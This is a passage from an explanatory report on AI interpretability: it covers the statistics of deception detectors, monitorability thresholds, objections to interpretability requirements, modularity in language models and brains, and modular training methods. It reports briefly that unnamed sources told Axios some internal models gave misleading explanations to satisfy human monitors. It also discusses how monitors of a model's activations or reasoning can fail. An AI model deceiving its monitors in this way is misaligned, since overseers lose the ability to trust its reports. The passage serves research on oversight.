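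A week later, OpenAI proposed basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To enforce that threshold, someone would have to decide what counts as reliable monitoring.

Suppose a detector flags signs of deception in a model's activations. It catches 95% of deceptive cases and falsely flags 1% of honest ones, and one case in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million cases, 100 are deceptive, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest cases, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%.

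The detector is still informative. An alarm raises the probability that a case is bad from 0.01% to 0.9%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about one in 200,000. But a rule that stopped training after every alarm would stop it about a hundred times for each real problem. Most alarms are correct only if false alarms are much rarer:

| False alarms among good cases | Correct alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are correct |
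|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 95% of bad cases. In practice, making it less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually makes it miss more bad cases.

These shares also depend on how common bad cases are, which nobody knows in advance. If one case in 100 were bad, about half of the original detector's alarms would be correct. A regulator therefore cannot simply require that most alarms be correct, because a developer whose model had more bad cases would meet that requirement more easily.

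The rule also has to define what counts as a case. OpenAI's classifiers examine every token. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in a million, with errors independent across tokens, about 10% of 100,000-token agent runs would trigger a false alarm.

A second check can remove most false alarms. If an investigator reviews every alarm and confirms 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain from the original million cases. This works only if the investigator does not share the detector's errors, as it might if both learned from the same examples.

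A developer would also have to prove that its detector meets the standard. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of bad cases, the developer would need it to catch 59 out of 59 independent known cases, because a detector that catches exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59. Researchers can create such cases by planting deception in models, but they cannot be sure that a detector that finds planted deception will also find deception that arises by accident.

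### Objections to a requirement

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object that a short explanation of a large model may not exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour people cannot deduce from a simple account of the parts. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thousand-page book contains about three megabytes of text, so an explanation of that length would be more than 600,000 times smaller than the model. *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether the difficulty comes from a temporary lack of good methods or from the nature of such large models.

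A large model does not necessarily need an equally large explanation. Many parameters presumably store facts, and an explanation can describe how a model looks up a capital city without listing every capital. The modular addition networks also had much shorter descriptions than their parameter counts suggested. But those networks did one mathematical task, and there is little reason to expect similarly short descriptions of how a model judges a legal argument.

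If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, regulators should not demand an explanation of a model's whole computation. They could still demand evidence from inside the model about a particular danger, much as meteorologists can forecast a storm without tracking each molecule of air. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying a model from the top down, by looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and using those patterns to control the model.

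Neel Nanda raises a different objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable assurance about a very capable model. Researchers cannot show that they have found everything important, so failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. He still supports interpretability research because it can add one imperfect layer of protection to several others, improve behavioural tests and help explain puzzling behaviour.

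Adding layers reduces risk only if they tend to fail in different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, and 10% if they miss the same attacks. A monitor that reads activations could therefore be worth adding to one that reads the chain of thought, even if it is no better, as long as it catches different attacks.

OpenAI already relies on several layers, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its "reasoning and actions". By that definition, a model could become less monitorable even if probes of its activations still worked. A rule based on monitorability would have to specify whether evidence from activations counts.

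A requirement could also backfire by rewarding explanations that only sound convincing, because a company that needs an explanation to sell its model has an incentive to produce one that satisfies the inspector. The AI Forge guide warns that automated explanation could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much. Models may also contribute to the problem. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites a report by the news site Axios in which unnamed sources described advanced internal models that gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

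Companies can also game documents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but does not see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

A regulator could require predictions instead of narratives. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks because of a certain direction in its activations. Before any test, the developer would have to predict how often the model will still refuse with that direction removed. An independent evaluator would then remove it and measure the refusal rate on prompts the developer had not seen. The developer could still choose an easy claim to test, so the regulator would also need to choose what the developer must predict.

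Such experiments require access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, but thezvi writes that the evaluators have received less, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not use black boxes for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the original, it would be an equivalent model that people could understand, and they could use it instead. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user may not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

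Rudin also disputes the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules predicted new arrests on data from Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see which rule applies to him and check whether the court has his age and record right. He can also object to the rule itself, for example because it treats young men more harshly than young women.

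Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would require companies selling a black box to report how well interpretable alternatives perform. The rule would be easy to apply to COMPAS, because its data are in meaningful columns such as age and previous offences. Text has no such columns, and no short list of rules can do what a large language model does. Rudin's rule therefore leaves developers free to use language models for tasks where no interpretable model performs as well.

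Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, adapts the idea to language models. He argues that a model's architecture should include several checkpoints between the input and the output, though the whole model need not be readable. Each checkpoint must hold something people can understand without a separate interpretability tool. The rest of the computation must also depend on it, so that changing the checkpoint changes what follows. Yang calls this property generative interpretability.

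In Yang's example, a customer asks an AI agent for a refund. One checkpoint is the amount the agent intends to pay, which the company can inspect and correct before any money moves. A chain of thought doesn't qualify as a checkpoint, because an auditor can read it only after the model has generated it, and it may not be faithful. A concept-bottleneck model has one suitable checkpoint, but he argues that one is too few to find which part of a long computation caused an error.

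Citing superposition, he rejects the stronger demand that every part be readable, because giving each direction a single meaning would greatly reduce how many concepts a model can represent. Cammarata's findings about neurons put this part of his argument in dispute.

Yang also claims that developers usually discard post-hoc tools at deployment and cannot systematically use them to make models safer. OpenAI's activation classifiers are a partial counterexample, because they monitor models while they run and can lead staff to stop a model. But they can only flag that something looks wrong, whereas the checkpoints Yang wants would let a person correct a wrong value before the computation continues.

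Yang's paper proposes combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which work with explicit concepts and rules, but it reports no experiment on a large model. Existing combinations mostly handle narrow tasks. NLProlog, for example, answers questions through a series of readable proof steps and uses a neural network to determine whether different words mean the same thing. A general-purpose version would need symbols for almost everything people talk about. Yang cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common knowledge in symbolic form, as evidence that people cannot build such a system by hand. He hopes to merge existing symbolic systems automatically instead.

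Even a working version would leave much of the computation opaque. The company could see that the agent had decided to refund $500 and could change the amount to $50, but the neural network that chose $500 would be as hard to interpret as before.

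## Modularity in brains and in language models

Yang's checkpoints would make a few points in a computation readable. Another proposal is to divide the computation into specialised parts, as the brain appears to do, so that people can study one at a time. Language models may already have such parts without anyone having designed those parts, but finding a part is much easier than explaining how it works.

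### Three kinds of modularity

A module is a part of a network that does one kind of work, is densely connected internally and depends little on the rest. People also tend to picture a module as being in one place. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

Structural modularity means that units connect densely within groups and sparsely between them. A company with two offices is structurally modular if people mostly talk to colleagues in their own office, even if both offices handle every kind of complaint. Functional modularity means that each group does one kind of work. The company's three tax lawyers are a functional group even if they sit in different offices and rarely speak to one another. Spatial modularity means that similar units lie close together, as on a piano, where neighbouring keys have similar pitches. However, piano keys do not connect to each other,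 and most pieces use keys from all over the keyboard.

Shuffling the neurons in a transformer's MLP layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's outputs exactly the same, so neurons that do similar work can be anywhere in the layer. They also need no special connections, because every neuron in an ordinary MLP receives the same input vector and adds to the same output vector.

Mixture-of-experts models have a modular structure. They split their MLP neurons into experts, and a small network called the router chooses among them for each token. Developers use this structure mainly to save computation, and nothing in the design guarantees that one expert will handle law and another grammar.

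In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), Cook, Akarca and colleagues trained small networks of this type on 82 short tasks of the kind psychologists use. Each layer had a small expert, a larger one and a shortcut that did no computation. If the tasks determined how the network used its experts, different training runs should have sent the same tasks to the larger experts, but the average correlation across 20 runs was only 0.03. The networks also depended on experts they hardly seemed to use. When the researchers blocked experts that contributed 2.5% or less of a layer's output, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 16.4%. Stable pathways that worked on their own formed only after the researchers changed the training. These networks were tiny and did not process language, so they are weak evidence about large language models, but they show that a network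 can have experts without functional modules.

### Specialised networks in the brain

Neuroscientists find specialised networks by comparing brain activity during two tasks that differ in one respect. To find the language network, they scan people reading sentences and people reading lists of made-up words, then look for areas that respond more to the sentences. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so activity in the visual areas largely cancels out.

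*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises findings on three brain networks. The language network lies mostly in the left hemisphere and responds strongly to language but not to arithmetic or music. The multiple-demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task involves space, words or numbers. The theory-of-mind network is active when people think about what someone believes or wants.

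A brain scan shows that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. The effects of brain damage are better evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of people with damage confined to the language areas, who had serious trouble with language but could still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others were thinking.

On its own, this is a single dissociation, and it has another possible explanation. Language might simply be more fragile than arithmetic, so that damage to a system they share would affect language first. A double dissociation rules this out, because it includes a second kind of damage with the opposite effect. Here is the pattern in an invented experiment on a language model:

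| Neurons switched off | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Group A | 50% | 88% |
| Group B | 89% | 45% |
| Random group of the same size | 89% | 89% |

If grammar were just more fragile than arithmetic, switching off group B should have damaged grammar more. The random group also rules out the number of missing neurons as the cause. But A and B may both need the rest of the network, and other neurons may also matter for grammar.

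Some neuroscientists object that the account of the language network relies too heavily on brain scans, or doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025).

### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' method to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two sets. A unit here is one position in the list of numbers a layer outputs. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list has 131,072 units, so 1% is about 1,300.

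Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". When the researchers switched off its language units, it mostly repeated "fool", but it still finished the sentence correctly when they switched off the same number of random units. Across ten models, switching off language units noticeably lowered scores on language tests, even when only 0.125% of all units were switched off. The method was less successful for other abilities, finding specialised units for reasoning in only three models and for social inference in four.

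Hanna and colleagues question whether the language result shows specialisation. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to pick out these units, and setting them to zero can break the whole model. The nonsense about the fox may therefore reflect general damage. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that scores fell much more on some language tests than on others, which is some evidence against a complete breakdown.

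Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas switching units off tests only whether the task needs them. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject, with tasks about its use, such as naming a country's capital.

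In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they found no single language network. Two circuits for formal tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared by a formal and a functional circuit. The difference between the two groups was clearer when they ran one task's circuit on another task. A formal circuit typically recovered 11% of the performance on another formal task, while circuits from one group recovered only 1 to 5% on tasks from the other. Circuits for the same kind of task could therefore substitute slightly for each other, even though most of their connections differed.

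Other studies have found units that several abilities share. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), various kinds of grammatical agreement depend on the same units in a model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested 20 models and found that ablating their theory-of-mind units generally also made them worse at pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. This suggests that language and social reasoning overlap in these models. They may also overlap in the brain, since the human theory-of-mind network helps people understand sarcasm.

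### Han and colleagues' 46 tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) reports a broader test with 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Each task had pairs of similar prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". In a social task, the model has to say how Ali feels after either winning or losing a competition.

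For every neuron in the model's MLPs, the researchers computed a score:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.5. Its score is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Another neuron might distinguish "keys" from "key" just as clearly but have no effect on the verb, so its gradient and score would be zero. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the examples in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or between 1,311 and 2,523 per model.

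They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of top neurons the tasks share, divided by the number that belong to either. This averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, that is about 457 and 117 shared neurons, so even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons on average. Tasks in different domains still overlap more than chance would predict, since two random sets of 2,000 from a model with two million neurons would share only about two.

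The scores are approximations, so the researchers also tested the neurons directly. While a model worked on one task, they set the top neurons for another task to their activations on the altered prompt.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
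| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains, though the difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning. The overall pattern held in each of the six models, open-weight versions of Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The neurons for the different domains mostly lay in the same middle and late layers, though language also used early ones.

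The researchers give one example that resembles the double dissociations of neuropsychology. They asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off the model's language neurons, it got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, and when they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about the rubber band.

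Making the effect visible in a single answer required switching off the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. The domains are less distinct at that level. Overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, and interventions on Qwen2.5 32B lowered scores on tasks in other domains by about 17 points. Each domain therefore seems to have a specialised core that gradually gives way to neurons with more general uses.

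Much of the large drop in accuracy also comes from the method. Activations from the altered prompt remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to their average values, Qwen2.5 32B lost only 1.8 points on physical reasoning, compared with 14.9 before, and 6.2 points on language, compared with 19.6. Using average values is closer to brain damage, where cells stop working but do not start sending the signals for a different question. The effects were still larger within domains than between them, but the model could evidently do most of its physical reasoning without what those neurons normally contribute.

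Tasks in the same domain also tend to share vocabulary and sometimes a prompt format, so Han and colleagues checked whether this could explain the grouping. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, clustering the tasks by shared neurons scored 0.78, while clustering them by the meaning of the prompts scored at most 0.39. They also tested GPT-2, an early model that can process the same words but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. But GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller, so its inability to reason may not be the only cause of this difference.

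The comparison with the brain rests partly on assumption. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but many of these tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

Han and colleagues' findings look more modular than those of Hanna and colleagues, who also compared individual neurons and found little overlap between most tasks. The earlier study used smaller models. Its neuron circuits also included a much larger share of each model, because they had to be sufficient for the task, and Han and colleagues' figures show that the domains become less distinct as more neurons are selected.

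Modules might save energy in the brain by keeping most neurons inactive during any one task. Training does not penalise a language model for using more neurons, so Han and colleagues suggest that the models became modular for another reason. If arithmetic and social reasoning used the same neurons, an adjustment that improved one could make the other worse. This interference would favour separate neurons in both brains and models, but the researchers did not observe the models during training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

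### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare models with brains by using a model's activations to predict brain activity. They give the model the same text that people read or heard in a scanner, fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the activations, and test the formula on new text. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random sets of the same size.

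Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, asked whether a specialised model better predicts the matching part of the brain. They made six versions of a model, for sensory, spatial, numerical, logical, social and abstract content, by giving it an instruction or training it further on relevant text. They call these versions experts, but each is a complete model, unlike the experts inside a mixture-of-experts layer.

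The researchers did this with three base models and tested them on scans of 62 people from three datasets. For each brain region, they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. The matching experts ranked above chance on average in all 18 combinations of base model, method and dataset, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Training models on pirate English and other unusual styles changed them far more but did not produce the same match.

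The effect was small. Pooled over all 62 people, the matching expert ranked between about a sixth and a half of a place above chance. Its predictions inside the region correlated with the real activity only about 0.001 more strongly than the other experts' did. Specialisation also made almost no difference to how well a model predicted the brain as a whole.

An instruction, which does not change the model's weights, worked about as well as further training. Sourati and colleagues infer that the relevant distinctions were already in the model and that the instruction brought them out. Their inference is compatible with functional modules but does not require them, because a model could represent social and numerical content differently using the same neurons.

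### From location to explanation

Even perfect modules might not be easy to understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles that engineers understand completely. The chip is modular in every sense, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions. Engineers know where each module is and how its outputs depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, so they could record and change anything in it.

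They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These transistors belong to simple general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game needed while starting up and another did not, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the ablation results alone might suggest.

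Recording the chip's activity could be just as misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Other methods picked up real signals, such as the clock, but none revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

The neurons that Han and colleagues found for physical reasoning could be like the Donkey Kong transistors. They might, for example, compare quantities or track which object a question is about, and the physical tasks might need these operations more often than the other tasks do. Researchers can know that a neuron matters for questions about floating and sinking without knowing how the model arrives at the answer that a rubber duck floats.

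But Han and colleagues' experiment was better designed for finding functions than the chip experiment. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip perform a single operation. Starting a game involves many operations, whereas a pair of prompts that differ in one detail comes closer to isolating one. Han and colleagues also checked whether neurons they had found with one task affected other tasks in the same domain. Jonas and Kording had only three games and doubted that the transistors they identified would matter in the same way for other games.

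Locating a function also narrows the search. In a model with two million MLP neurons, the top 0.1% for a task is 2,000, few enough for researchers to examine individually with automated help. They would then have to explain how these neurons work together and how attention supplies their inputs. Jonas and Kording suggest a demanding test for understanding part of a system, which is to describe its inputs, outputs and workings so accurately that an artificial replacement would do the same job. Tigges and colleagues tried something similar with single neurons, replacing activations with estimates based on written descriptions. Han and colleagues did not attempt such a test for a whole domain.

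People can also intervene on a part without understanding it. If a dangerous ability depended on its own set of neurons, a developer could switch them off, or monitor them for signs that the model was using the ability. This works only if the neurons do little else and the model needs them for the ability. Han and colleagues' language neurons came close to meeting the first condition, since changing them lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The physical-reasoning neurons did not meet the second, because performance fell so little when they were fixed at their average values.

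The domains are also a poor fit for many safety questions. None of the 46 tasks tested whether a model would deceive anyone. Deceiving a person takes language, an idea of what that person believes and often some planning, so it would probably involve several domains. A social-reasoning module could be active both when a model comforts a user and when it manipulates one, so an auditor could not tell which was happening from the module's activity alone.

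## Training networks to be modular

Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in language models that had been trained in the ordinary way, but the four domains became less distinct as the researchers counted more neurons. A developer could try to get cleaner modules by training for them, which is a form of intrinsic interpretability. Researchers have tried this by penalising long connections, making neighbouring units behave alike, and assigning different tasks to different parts of a model. Such constraints usually reduce accuracy somewhat or require more computing power. For safety purposes, that tradeoff is worthwhile only if people then understand the model better.

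### Penalising long connections

Shuffling the neurons in a layer of an ordinary network changes nothing, so training has no reason to put related neurons together. In a brain, a long nerve fibre takes up more space and energy than a short one and delays the signal. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjectured that this is why brains are more modular than artificial networks. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives artificial neurons positions too. It lays out each layer as a row, stacks the rows, and trains the network on this loss:

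loss = prediction error + λ(sum of d|w| + sum of y|b|)

Here w is the weight of a connection and d is its length, the distance across plus the distance up. The second sum covers each neuron's adjustable offset b, multiplied by the gap y between rows. The number λ sets how much the wiring matters compared with the prediction error. If all connections had the same length, this would be a standard sparsity penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero wherever they are. Multiplying by length puts more pressure on the weights of long connections.

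Suppose that rows are one unit apart, as are neighbouring neurons within a row. A connection to the neuron directly above has length 1, and a connection to the neuron two places along from that one has length 3. If both connections have a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for the short one and 1.5 for the long one, before multiplying by λ.

Ordinary training can reduce this cost only by changing the weights, and it can get stuck with long connections that the network needs. The method therefore also swaps neurons within a row. In the example, swapping the distant neuron with the one directly above would cut the cost of its connection from 1.5 to 0.5. If the displaced neuron has a connection of weight 0.1 to the same neuron below, that connection's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the total falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Both neurons keep their connections, so the network computes exactly what it did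 before. Trying every arrangement would take too long, so the software looks for swaps only every 200 training steps and only for the neurons with the largest weights.

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on formulas whose structure they knew. One network had to compute two results from four numbers, with each result depending on a different pair. It split into two separate networks. Another had to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the distance between two points. One of its layers kept a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the sum under the root. A third network needed only six hidden neurons to separate two crescents of points, and the researchers could write its whole computation as one formula.

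They also trained a network to add modulo 59, the task on which Zhong and colleagues had found the Clock and the Pizza. Researchers had previously needed extra mathematical processing to see that such networks arrange numbers in a circle, but in this network the circles were visible directly in the values of individual neurons. Two of its three modules used circles, and the third used a three-dimensional bow-tie shape.

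Removing any one of the three modules cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but in a simple majority vote, two voters who agree can still win without the third. Each module may instead supply part of the evidence, as the circles did in the Pizza network. The picture of the connections showed three modules, but not how they combined. The connections also varied between training runs, and changing the starting weights by about a millionth was enough to make them noticeably different.

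| Task | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired training |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with separate inputs (error) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts (error) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points (error) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Inferring a multiplier from one example (error) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Crescents, modular addition and permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

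The errors remained small, though the error for the distance formula rose about elevenfold. All the networks were tiny, and none took more than two hours to train on an ordinary processor.

Only one of the networks Liu and colleagues trained was a transformer. It had two layers and had to infer an unknown multiplier from a single example, then apply it to a new number. Several neurons were correlated with the multiplier, but none determined it alone, and pairs of neurons encoded it in non-linear ways. So even a very sparse transformer trained on a very simple task did not represent each quantity with its own neuron. Liu and colleagues describe their tasks as "small-scale toy problems" and say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger ones, but they suggest trying it on a large language model.

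### Does it help to find circuits?

In a later test, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) used software to look for circuits instead of relying on what people could see. The paper compares five ways of training small networks to recognise handwritten digits: ordinary training, the sparsity penalty alone, that penalty plus connection lengths, that penalty plus neuron swaps, and the full method.

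To find neurons that detect circles, he gave each network an 8 and a 3. He copied activations, one neuron at a time, from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. To find neurons for straight lines, he did the same with pairs such as 4 and 9. He then measured how much the circuit's output scores differed from the full network's.

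| Training | Mismatch, circles | Mismatch, straight lines | Sparsity of circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| Sparsity penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Full brain-inspired method | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

The full method did best on every measure, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came with the sparsity penalty. The positions and swaps improved the results further for circles, but for straight lines the difference between 1.38 and 1.33 is well within the margin of error. One hope behind the test was to make the method practical for large models, but the search for circuits was only about 2% faster than in the ordinary network, which is too little to do so.

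Swapping also made training much slower and used about 1.5 times as much memory. The finished network was about 2% slower to run than one trained with the sparsity penalty alone.

Nainani wanted to help researchers find circuits faster, not to explain this network, so the results show little about what the circuits do. For example, neurons that distinguish an 8 from a 3 might respond to the 8's two closed loops or to the ink on its left side. He also warns that making a network very sparse could make its remaining neurons polysemantic, in which case a smaller circuit would not be easier to understand.

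### Language models with maps

Topographic language models apply a related idea to networks that process real text. Their units are arranged so that those close together respond in similar ways, as neighbouring neurons in the brain often do. Most of this work is by people who want to explain the brain and hope for better interpretability as a side benefit.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave each of the 784 outputs of every attention and MLP layer a place on a 28-by-28 grid. For each layer, they calculated a spatial loss:

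spatial loss = ½(1 − corr(r, 1/distance))

For every pair of units, r measures how closely their activations rise and fall together over a batch of text, and corr is the ordinary correlation between the r values and the inverse distances. Training minimises the usual next-token prediction error plus 2.5 times each layer's spatial loss.

In a simple example, three units, A, B and C, sit in a row with a spacing of 1. The inverse distances are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. If both neighbouring pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and the distant pair has 0.2, the similarities correlate perfectly with the inverse distances and the spatial loss is 0. If these values are swapped, the correlation is −1 and the loss is 1. To save computation, the researchers calculated the loss on five small random neighbourhoods per layer at each step.

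In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) compare weights instead of activations. They arrange the neurons of an MLP layer on a sheet, together with their incoming weights, and blur the sheet so that each neuron's weights mix with its neighbours'. Training then favours weights that resemble their blurred copy, which encourages neighbouring neurons to have similar weights.

The third model, *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2024), changes the attention layer instead of adding a loss. When the layer compares two tokens, it pools neighbouring numbers in one token's vector before matching them with the other's. Each number in the layer's output can also draw only on nearby values. The model uses one attention head per layer instead of several to keep the map simple.

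| Model | Test | Ordinary version | Topographic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM, 12 layers | Grammar (BLiMP) | 76 | 71 |
| TopoLM, 12 layers | Language understanding (GLUE) | 65 | 68 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | Language understanding (GLUE) | 76.9 | 75.3 |

The models' GLUE scores are not comparable because the models differ in design and training. The ordinary version of Topoformer also had a single attention head, and a version with several heads scored 78.1.

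The grammar test suggests that TopoLM performs noticeably worse than an ordinary model, although Rathi and colleagues describe the difference as close to nothing. In the test, a model chooses the acceptable sentence from each pair, so guessing would score 50. TopoLM scored 71 and the ordinary model 76, which means TopoLM lost about a fifth of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. TopoLM also gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. It scored higher on GLUE, which the researchers say may be because the spatial loss reduces overfitting. Deb and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters and report grammar scores comparable to an ordinary model's in one case and close to it in another.

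The models developed maps. TopoLM formed some clusters of units that respond more to verbs and others of units that respond more to nouns. On a clustering measure with a maximum of 1, TopoLM scored 0.48 and the ordinary model 0.11. The human brain scored 0.96, but a brain scanner averages the signals of many neurons, which makes neighbouring readings more alike. When the researchers imitated this averaging in the models, TopoLM's score rose to 0.81, but the ordinary model's also rose, to 0.60.

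TopoLM also reproduced the finding of one brain imaging study that verbs and nouns produced different patterns of activity if they were concrete but not if they were abstract. With the same words, TopoLM's clustering score was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones.

In the TopoNets language models, neurons clustered by how much of the preceding text influenced them. Some clusters depended on short stretches, others on long ones, and a third kind fitted neither pattern. Topoformer's maps separated living from non-living things and concrete from abstract meanings, but separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only weakly. When Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer with their nouns and verbs, they found no reliable clusters, although activity varied smoothly across the model. A smooth map can therefore be organised around something other than the property a researcher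 is testing for.

### What a map explains

Binhuraib and colleagues examined most directly whether the maps could be interpreted. Topoformer used much the same units for sentences about animals and sentences about objects, with small differences in how active they were. The map made those differences easy to see, but the dimensions along which the model and the human language network were organised "were not easily interpreted", and the researchers concluded that the problem of interpretability was far from solved.

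Deb and colleagues write that a topographic layout makes AI models more interpretable. Their experiments measured performance, efficiency and resemblance to the brain, but did not test whether people could better explain or predict a model's behaviour. They found that stronger topography makes a model's activity vary along fewer independent directions. This could make the activity easier to describe, but it could also mean that the model packs its concepts into less space, with more overlap between them.

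The maps help so little partly because they show only spatial modularity. TopoLM's units can connect to units anywhere in the next layer, so a cluster of verb units need not work as a module. Researchers would have to switch the cluster off to find out whether the model uses it to handle verbs.

A researcher who only wants a map of a model may not need special training. Deb and colleagues mention methods that rearrange the units of a finished model so that similar ones lie together, without changing what the units represent. They see this as a weakness because the model gains none of the efficiency of a trained layout. But it is an advantage for someone trying to understand an existing model, because the map shows the model that people use.

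### Experts with assigned roles

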